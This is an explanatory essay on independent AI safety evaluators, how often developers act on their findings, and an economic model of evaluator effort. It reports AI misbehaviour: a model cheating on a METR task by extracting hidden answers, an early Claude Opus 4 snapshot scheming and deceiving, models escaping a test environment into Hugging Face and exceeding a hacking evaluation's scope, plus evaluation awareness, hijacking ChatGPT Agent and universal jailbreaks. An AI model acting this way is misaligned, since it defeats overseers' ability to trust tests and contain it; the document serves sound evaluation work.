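# Incentives of Independent AI Safety Evaluators When Developers Act on Only Some of Their Findings

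## Who tests AI systems before release

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test each new model themselves before release, and several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let outsiders do part of the testing. A developer is the company that builds an AI system and decides whether to release it. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the system or reviews the developer's evidence that it is safe. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before a system reaches the public or goes into wide use inside the company. Evaluators check whether a model could help someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, whether it lies or does things nobody asked for, and whether the developer's safeguards work. A finding is any flaw, risk or gap in the evidence that an evaluator reports to the developer.

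The evaluator looks for problems and the developer decides what to do about them, but much of the benefit of a fix goes to people involved in neither. The arrangement also depends on the developer's goodwill. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

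### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent American nonprofit that studies AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It grew out of the evaluation work of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR says it began by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to AI research, and has more recently studied whether anyone would notice an agent doing something no human intended.

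*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the specialities of other small groups. Transluce favours white-box evaluation, in which testers study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. SecureBio assesses biological risks. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception. When it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it looked for strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming", which is roughly pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate (the engagement is listed in Apollo's *Scheming research*).

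Commercial firms also test models. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model, the company named METR, Apollo, the British and American government institutes, and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC (2026) reported. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic engaged Faculty's staff in September 2026 to test safeguards and model behavior.

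Governments also test models. The two most important institutes for pre-deployment testing are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes it as a joint effort to build recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. According to UK AISI, the network has also begun to write guidance for private evaluators.

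### One engagement, from scope to publication

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a convenient example because METR recorded what it received and on what terms. SecureBio's published rules cover some of the steps missing from METR's account.

Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The evaluator and developer then agree on what the evaluator will test, which version of the model it will get, for how long, and what it must keep secret. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the public one, and another without safety filters or safety training, since a determined user may find a way around both.

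Some evaluators get more access to models than others. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and received a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Evaluators told Axios, however, that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limit.

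METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In one task the model cheated by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. With more time, an evaluator might have written tasks that were harder to cheat on and so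 narrowed the range.

Evaluators tend to have too little time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a later model, Astra, and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, as NPR noted. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think that limited time, limited access to models and limited information can all make evaluations less rigorous.

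After testing, the evaluator writes up its findings and shows them to the developer first. SecureBio lets the developer mark confidential business information for removal, but not unfavourable results.

The developer alone decides how to respond to the findings. It can add safeguards, retrain the model, postpone the release, disclose the problem and ship anyway, or do nothing. Sometimes it acts quickly. When CAISI's staff combined several flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent into an attack that worked about half the time, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the company.

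Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a document released with the model that reports its safety tests and may include a few lines on an outside evaluator's results. The evaluator may also publish its own account, subject to its contract. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review.

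### Running tests, reviewing methods, judging the argument

"Evaluation" covers at least three jobs, and a day spent on one buys something quite different from a day spent on another.

An evaluator's most familiar job is running tests to learn something new about the model. It may repeat the developer's own tests to check the results, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. It may also use its own methods, which is how OpenAI says it scopes independent laboratory work.

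An evaluator can also review the developer's methods without testing the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives the example of checking whether a high score on a pathogen test shows that the model could help build a weapon or only that it knows a lot of microbiology. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. METR sent OpenAI recommendations and later published them with an account of OpenAI's follow-up. The Forum concedes that a review on paper cannot catch a mistake that shows up only when somebody runs the test.

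The broadest task for an evaluator is to judge the developer's whole risk argument, the reasoning from test results and safeguards to a claim that the danger is acceptable. Anthropic publishes risk reports that make such arguments, and METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on AI automating research and development. Reviewers look for missing evidence, unstated assumptions and conclusions that go beyond the data. How well they can do this depends largely on how much private evidence the developer shares. Some developers have recently gone further by hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

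Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, finds it odd that people so often lump together generating facts and analysing evidence. He argues that the two take different skills and that it is not obvious one organisation should do both. He also suspects that developers, rather than outsiders, will produce most of the facts that matter. METR both generates facts and analyses evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, collected non-public information from each company, and used the test results and the information to judge the risk.

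It can be harder to tell whether a developer has acted on a reviewer's finding than on a tester's. If a tester breaks a safeguard, the developer can patch it and the tester can try again. If a reviewer says that an argument is weak, the developer might run new experiments or just rewrite a paragraph, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it did.

### The size of the field

The best count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study that traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to whoever carried it out. It found 519 evaluations. Developers did 68% of them themselves, which leaves about 166 for everyone else, or a little over two per system card. The same few outside organisations appear across different developers. The figures leave out work that developers and evaluators don't disclose. They are also a poor guide to effort, because an afternoon's run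 of a question set can count for as much as weeks of probing.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government-licensed evaluators, told NPR that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. Most are small. METR, for example, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. By comparison, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate, published in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, was too low.

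Money has become less of an obstacle, at least for METR. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. According to Business Standard, Barnes said the organisation was short of talent rather than funds. At the time, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

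### The economics of one more day

An evaluator's effort is the skilled working days it spends searching for flaws. Those days cost money in wages and equipment. The top METR salary comes to roughly $2,200 per working day. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a single unpublished software vulnerability, which a tester might want in order to build a realistic hacking test, can sell for $50,000 to $100,000. A day spent testing one model also can't be spent on other work, so an evaluator with 40 people cannot give every model a month.

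Whether to spend another day testing depends on what that day adds, which economists call its marginal benefit. Someone who proofreads a wedding invitation will catch most of the errors on the first reading, perhaps one on the second, and very likely none on the fifth. The fifth reading can be a waste even though the five together may have been worth the trouble. The marginal benefit is hard to judge for AI models because nobody knows in advance how many errors there are or how bad the worst one is.

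Some of the benefit of a safety finding goes to people other than the developer and the evaluator. This part is called a spillover. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. If someone had found the gap in OpenAI's containment a month earlier, much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face, which had no say in how long anyone searched.

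An evaluator that reports no serious flaws may have searched hard and found a sound model, or may have barely looked. Economists call this hidden effort, or moral hazard. The payer cannot observe the work and so cannot tie pay to it directly. A customer who pays a garage to check the brakes has the same problem, since a careful mechanic and a lazy one look the same if the brakes hold for a year. Disclosures like SecureBio's show how many days the evaluator had the model, but they cannot show how well it used that time.

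METR, Apollo and SecureBio all assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Each could be tempted to free ride, searching less hard wherever it expects the others' work to bring the same benefit. Their specialities limit this temptation, since checking whether a model helps people with pathogens is no substitute for looking for sabotage. The temptation is strongest where their areas overlap.

One more day of testing on Astra, which SecureBio did not do, would have taken a day of its specialists' time and might have delayed OpenAI by a day. If SecureBio had found a flaw, OpenAI would have decided whether to fix it, and a fix would mostly have protected people with no connection to either organisation.

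## How often developers act on outside findings

A developer can respond to a finding by fixing the flaw, postponing the release, disclosing the problem and releasing anyway, or doing nothing. Other responses are less clear-cut. The developer can reduce the danger, for example by training a filter that stops most attacks of a certain kind, or leave the model unchanged and watch for users who exploit the weakness. It can reject the finding and explain why. If the finding is an objection to a written argument, the developer can also send the evaluator private evidence that answers it. The evaluator may then drop the objection even though nothing has changed for the model's users.

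The uptake rate (α) is the probability that a developer acts on a finding. It is convenient for working out how hard an evaluator should search, but it depends heavily on what counts as acting. Suppose two developers each receive ten equally serious findings. One halves the danger from all ten, while the other eliminates the danger from five and ignores the rest. Both have reduced the total danger by the same amount. If any action counts, the first developer's uptake rate is 100% and the second's is 50%. If only a complete fix counts, the first developer's rate is zero and the second's is still 50%.

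A developer could act on 90% of an evaluator's findings by dealing with nine trivial ones and leaving the one that matters. A high rate also doesn't show that the evaluator made a difference, since the developer might have found and fixed the same flaws by itself.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

The best-documented case is METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, because both organisations published counts. OpenAI was about to release the gpt-oss weights and could not recall them or add safeguards afterwards, so it wanted to know the worst that somebody could do with them. To simulate an attacker, its researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. They gave one version extra training in biology and another in hacking exercises, then tested whether either reached "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's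 policy on severe harms, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review these methods but not to repeat the experiments, explaining in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary infrastructure. The reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

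OpenAI also set the limits of the review. METR could recommend additional tests or better elicitation, meaning better ways to draw out the most a model can do. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. It did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and then released the result for others to build on.

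The 14-day rule affects the uptake rate by excluding some proposals before anyone recommends them. A proposal that needed two months of laboratory work was out of scope, so OpenAI never had to refuse it and no one counted it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a published laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, so that test could decide whether a model counted as High.

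OpenAI adopted eight of the 17 by METR's count, or nine by another count. The middle column below is METR's totals minus its high-urgency figures.

| Type of recommendation | High urgency | Less urgent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 (partly addressed) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
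| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

The figure of nine is harder to trace. METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. But the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives only combined figures for all three reviewers. OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. These totals are also hard to reconcile with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations leaves only five from SecureBio and Kang, yet six of theirs would have to be high-urgency. Presumably OpenAI merged some overlapping suggestions, or the two organisations labelled them differently.

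One recommendation could account for the difference between eight and nine. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI counts this as implemented because it clarified the wording in its paper, but METR counts it as only partly addressed.

Urgency seems to matter more than category. OpenAI adopted five of the six recommendations METR had marked as urgent and three of the 11 others. It adopted five of seven elicitation recommendations but only two of six proposed tests, and urgency could explain that gap, because METR had marked four of the elicitation items as urgent and only one of the tests. A developer might also prefer improving an experiment it is already running to building a new one in under three weeks. But among the less urgent items, OpenAI adopted one of three elicitation recommendations and one of five tests, which is no real difference with numbers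 this small.

OpenAI made substantive changes. It added biology protocols containing deliberate errors to the attacker's training data, and it fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, then reran all the models on the corrected one. It stated its assumptions about an attacker's computing power, expertise and data, and it separated cases where a model refused a task from cases where it couldn't do it. METR scored these changes fairly generously. It had asked for plots, for the biology and hacking tests, of how performance rises with more computation at the time of use. OpenAI says it added both. METR found them for only one evaluation but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

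The reviewers' work improved the evidence about the model but did not change the model or the outcome. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and the company released the weights in August 2025.

### The criteria that stayed private

METR's request for clear criteria is the most revealing of the 17. OpenAI first replied that it classifies models through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

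METR reports no explanation for why the thresholds were kept secret. The reason is probably that publishing a threshold would limit the developer's discretion. Anyone could then point out that a model had passed it, while OpenAI's framework reserves the final decision for an overall judgement. Lack of time can't be the reason, since the thresholds already existed and publishing them would have taken an afternoon. METR concedes that developers have to keep revising their thresholds as they add new tests. It suggests updating them regularly and showing them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

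OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three other urgent recommendations, without naming the reviewers who made them. One reviewer wanted every evaluation to give the model several attempts and keep the best, but OpenAI expected little gain from rerunning everything. Another recommendation was to compare refusals between open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would yield little information.

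The last recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that removing the test would leave a major gap. Keeping it may have been less cautious than it sounds. ProtocolQA was the only biology test on which o3 had fallen short of the experts, so requiring it could make it harder for a model to count as High. In an uptake rate, this counts as a refusal regardless of which side was right.

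OpenAI neither adopted the remaining eight recommendations nor discussed them individually in the model card. It did tell METR why it turned down METR's recommendations.

### Flaws that an evaluator can demonstrate

OpenAI moved much faster when outsiders broke into its products. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both within a business day. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis its staff found that they could get past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent.

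If CAISI had stopped at that first stage, it would have reported two flaws that seemed minor, and OpenAI could reasonably have given them low priority. With further work, CAISI turned them into a working attack. The probability that a developer acts therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator spends its time looking for another flaw or showing how serious the last one is.

OpenAI's responses to UK AISI's work, which began in May 2025, were more varied. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests, in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI let it test prototypes, read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and work without risking an account ban. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

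UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to fix its policy enforcement, and some to further train its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI writes that it "triaged" the reports but does not say how many it resolved. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first. Counting only complete fixes would miss most of the value of this partial mitigation and monitoring.

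Apollo's advice to Anthropic in 2025 is harder to classify. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved during development, and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it internally or publicly. Anthropic reported the advice in the model's system card and instead released a later version in which, it said, it had largely dealt with the problem. But developers rarely release early snapshots, and Anthropic was still training the model, so it is unclear whether Apollo's advice changed what Anthropic did or Anthropic was already fixing the problem.

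Developers sometimes respond to a finding with a promise. On August 3, 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had exceeded the permitted scope of a hacking evaluation that began on July 25. In its account of such incidents, OpenAI committed to working with national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers on safer testing practices. Whether that counts as acting on the finding depends on what the group does next.

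### Objections to a written argument

METR reviewed each of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports twice, first as it received the report and again after Anthropic revised it, and published both reviews. Comparing them shows how a developer responds to criticism of its reasoning. METR (2026) recommends that readers rely on the earlier review.

The first pair concerned Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR sent Anthropic its review on February 25 and received a revised report on March 3. In the second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR removed two of its eight "significant" issues and six of its 15 minor ones because of the revisions. Significant issues are those that create meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion.

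Anthropic had six days, and most of the issues it resolved were ones a writer could fix in that time. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic's central argument treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as almost the only source of dangerous goals, that Anthropic did not specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, and that it gave no reasoning for two of its claims.

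Many of the remaining issues needed new experiments. METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If Opus 4.6 can do that, its good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR also wanted direct measurements of how well the model could hide its reasoning after researchers had pushed it to do so.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain which findings developers act on. Anthropic could have resolved one significant issue by adding a couple of sentences. METR wanted the company to state, as it had in its 2025 report, that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. The revised version still lacked the statement.

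Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and several of the answers led METR to withdraw or soften an objection. In one case, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that a basic manual check by its staff suggested those were no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. The downgrade was sensible from METR's point of view, but it did not improve the public report.

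The next review covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Five had given other answers before Anthropic followed up with them, and one of the five never directly answered the question.

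METR objected to Anthropic's summary of the result and to its leaving the word "modest" out of the report. METR removed both objections from its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because it expected Anthropic to make the corrections, but it kept four significant issues. First, the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Second, METR doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. Third, it wanted an argument that AI research would become automatable before other dangerous kinds of research. Fourth, it noted that AI could speed up progress dramatically without automating research completely.

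METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated any important field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. When an evaluator accepts a developer's conclusion for reasons of its own, the developer is under less pressure to fix its argument.

Changes over longer periods are even harder to attribute. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR had raised much the same concern in March, but so had many other people. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's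 early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR may have prompted the announcement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

### What the counts are worth

There seems to be no general dataset on how often developers fix the flaws that outsiders report in AI systems. The available figures come from METR and OpenAI, each describing work it took part in.

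| Findings | Counted by | Raised | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, METR's recommendations | METR | 17 | 8 |
| gpt-oss, all three reviewers | OpenAI | 22 | 11 |
| ChatGPT Agent flaws, from CAISI | OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Biological safeguards, from UK AISI | OpenAI | more than 12 | not stated |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, significant issues | METR | 8 | 2 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, minor issues | METR | 15 | 6 |
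| Automated research section, significant issues | METR | 5 | 1 expected |
| Automated research section, minor issues | METR | 4 | 1 expected |

An average of these rows would mean very little because it would count a patched security hole the same as a corrected sentence. The rows also cover only two developers, and one evaluator supplied most of the findings.

The sample is also biased, probably towards cases that make developers look responsive, because developers review much of this material before publication. OpenAI's contracts require outside assessors to get its written approval, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews. The developers seem to have used these powers lightly in the cases above. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they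 changed none of their own conclusions. But the one material edit that OpenAI requested in METR's gpt-oss summary removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper, which METR had used to show how OpenAI followed up on the request for clear criteria.

Unpublished findings are a larger problem. A developer has little reason to announce that it did nothing about a warning, and an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to. OpenAI told the CAISI story in a post about the benefits of working with governments, where it was unlikely to choose an example in which it took six months to respond. The two fixes out of two therefore show how fast OpenAI can act, but they may not be typical.

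Evaluators may also censor themselves. OpenAI's 14-day rule openly excluded slow and expensive proposals from the start. An evaluator can privately apply a similar rule if it wants the developer to invite it back, or if it is tired of writing recommendations that the developer doesn't act on. The developer would then adopt a larger share of its recommendations, but they would be less useful. METR asked twice for the High criteria, which suggests that it was not doing this, at least on the question it cared about most.

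Some errors instead make developers look less responsive than they are. Adding a minor suggestion to a list takes an evaluator almost no effort, and METR's 11 less urgent recommendations pull its overall rate well below the rate for urgent ones. Developers may also fix things without telling anyone. And METR compared versions of Anthropic's sabotage report that were three weeks apart, too soon to catch a recommendation that takes months to carry out. In March 2026, for instance, METR advised Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Even if Anthropic has since done so, the March figures would not include it.

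## How much effort an evaluator chooses

A developer that ignores half of what outsiders tell it loses the benefit of those findings. It may also receive fewer findings, because evaluators who expect to be ignored have less reason to search. A small economic model illustrates how large this second effect could be, but nobody has measured most of the quantities in it, and the dollar figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

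### One evaluator and one flaw

Suppose an AI system has one serious flaw, and one evaluator has to decide how much effort to spend looking for it. Effort (e) is measured in skilled working days, so 80 days could mean one person for 16 weeks or eight people for two. Each day costs c, which covers wages, equipment and the value of whatever else the evaluator could have done with the time.

Longer searches are more likely to succeed, but each day adds less than the day before. A standard way to write this is

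p = 1 − exp(−λe)

where p is the detection probability and λ (lambda) is how easy the flaw is to find. When λ is small, it is roughly the chance that a day's work finds the flaw if earlier days have missed it. With λ = 0.02, an evaluator has a 33% chance of finding the flaw in 20 days, 63% in 50 days and 80% in 80 days.

The same curve appears in related research. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, assume that each round of testing has at least some fixed chance of finding any given unrepaired attack, and prove that the attack's chance of surviving shrinks at least exponentially with the number of rounds. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an AI agent whose customer does not see how much computation it chooses to spend on a task. They model answer quality with the same curve and fit it to the accuracy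 of open-weight models.

Once the evaluator reports the flaw, the developer acts on it with probability α and so avoids harm worth H. The value of α depends on the developer's own costs and benefits, but the evaluator takes it as given. The evaluator's reward for a finding is

B = b + mαH + r

where b is any payment for reporting a flaw, r is the value of the reputation it earns, and m is the weight it puts on avoided harm. An evaluator with m = 1 cares as much about a dollar of harm to strangers as about a dollar of its own. Only the middle term contains α, because the evaluator collects b and r whether or not the developer fixes anything. A flat fee for the whole job doesn't appear at all. It can persuade an evaluator to take the job, but the evaluator earns the same fee for a lazy search as for a thorough one.

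On average, e days of searching bring in Bp and cost ce. One more day raises p by about λ exp(−λe), so it is worth λB exp(−λe) to the evaluator. The evaluator should keep going until that equals the cost of the day:

λB exp(−λe) = c

Solving for e gives the evaluator's best effort,

e* = (1/λ) ln(λB/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds only if λB is greater than c. Otherwise even the first day costs more than it is worth, and the evaluator does only what its contract requires.

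Replacing B with αH gives the best effort for society, because under the usual economic standard, care is efficient when the cost of a little more equals the extra benefit to everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this standard to AI developers' precautions. All of the avoided harm counts, not just the fraction m. The payment b drops out because it only moves money from one party to another. Reputation mostly drops out too, because an evaluator often gains it at its rivals' expense.

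### A worked example

Let λ = 0.02, c = $2,000, H = $10 million and m = 0.1, with b and r both zero. This describes something like a grant-funded nonprofit that gives avoided harm only a tenth of its full weight. The evaluator will search only if a finding is worth more than c/λ, or $100,000, to it.

If the developer acts on half of findings, B is 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500,000. The first day of work costs $2,000 and gives the evaluator a 2% chance of receiving B, which is worth about $10,000. By day 80 the evaluator has probably found the flaw already, so another day adds only 0.4 percentage points to p. That is worth $2,000, the same as the day costs, so the evaluator plans for about 80 days. The best effort for society is about 196 days.

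| Uptake rate (α) | Evaluator's effort | Chance it finds the flaw | Best effort for society | Average harm avoided by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 days | 0.90 | 230 days | $9.0 million |
| 0.5 | 80 days | 0.80 | 196 days | $4.0 million |
| 0.25 | 46 days | 0.60 | 161 days | $1.5 million |
| 0.1 | contract minimum | near 0 | 115 days | near 0 |

When α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the average harm avoided falls from $4 million to $1.5 million. If the evaluator had kept working for 80 days, the average would have been $2 million, so $500,000 of the drop comes from the evaluator working less.

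The gap between the evaluator's effort and the best effort for society is 115 days in each of the first three rows. It equals (1/λ) ln(1/m), which doesn't contain α, so evaluators work more when the developer is more responsive but still fall short by the same number of days. Closing the gap at α = 0.5 with pay alone would require offering $4.5 million for the finding. The loss from the gap, after subtracting the cost of the extra days, is about $670,000.

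### What low uptake does and doesn't change

An evaluator that cuts back when a developer ignores its reports is partly right to do so, because finding a flaw that nobody will fix does little good. Each time α halves, the evaluator's effort and the best effort for society both fall by 35 days. But the evaluator stops searching far too early, at α = 0.1, when the best effort for society is still 115 days. The best effort for society doesn't reach zero until α falls to 0.01.

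If an evaluator doesn't care about harm but is paid $500,000 for any valid flaw, it searches for 80 days whatever the developer does. This protects its effort, but at α = 0.01 those 80 days would cost about $161,000 and avoid only $80,000 of harm on average. If the evaluator is paid only when the developer fixes the flaw, the payment is worth α × $500,000 to it, so low uptake discourages it again. Reputation can also keep an evaluator working. With r = $100,000, the nonprofit in the example would work for about 35 days at α = 0.1 instead of doing the minimum.

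The reward can also include a negative term. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says testers should not hold equity in the developer, because they would gain from doing a poor job and letting the release go ahead. Suppose the nonprofit's staff would lose $300,000 on their shares if the developer acted on the flaw. At α = 0.5, this reduces B to $350,000 and shortens the search to 63 days.

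An evaluator can sometimes raise α by its own work, as CAISI did when it turned two apparently minor flaws in ChatGPT Agent into a working attack. This work adds to the cost of the search. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of generating candidate reports from the costs of validating them, establishing their impact, preparing evidence for a fix, and getting the fix shipped. Suppose that, after finding a flaw, the evaluator could raise α from 0.25 to 0.5 by spending another 20 days proving how serious the flaw was. The proof would cost $40,000 and raise the reward from $250,000 to $500,000. Expecting this, the evaluator would also search for 76 days instead of 46.

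A bigger complication is that many evaluators don't get to choose how long they work. Suppose an evaluator would choose to do 80 days of work at α = 0.5, but the developer allows enough time for only 20. If α fell to 0.25, the evaluator would choose 46 days but still do 20. Uptake affects its effort only when α drops below about 0.15. For such an evaluator, extra time matters much more than better uptake. Suppose one specialist would have spent the fifth day that SecureBio lost on Astra searching for the flaw in the example. At α = 0.5, that day would have been worth about $9,000 to the evaluator and $91,000 to society.

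Low uptake of findings should reduce evaluators' effort most where they have discretion, such as over whether to keep studying released models or which developers to spend time on. It can also lead them to work less carefully within a fixed number of days, which nobody outside would see.

### How hard the flaw is to find

The example treats λ as known, but it varies widely, even for one model. Davies, who leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that attacks AI systems to test them, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that getting past one set of safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting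 for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

On the curve above, the average time to find a flaw is 1/λ, or 50 days in the example. A seven-hour search is about one working day, so λ for those safeguards would be around 1. The flaw in the example is therefore roughly 50 times harder to find. Uptake has little effect on whether the evaluator finds easier flaws. With λ = 1, the evaluator would search for five and a half days at α = 0.5 and about four days at α = 0.1, and would almost certainly find the flaw in both cases. Low uptake therefore mainly discourages evaluators from searching for subtle problems, such as a tendency to sabotage work in rare circumstances.

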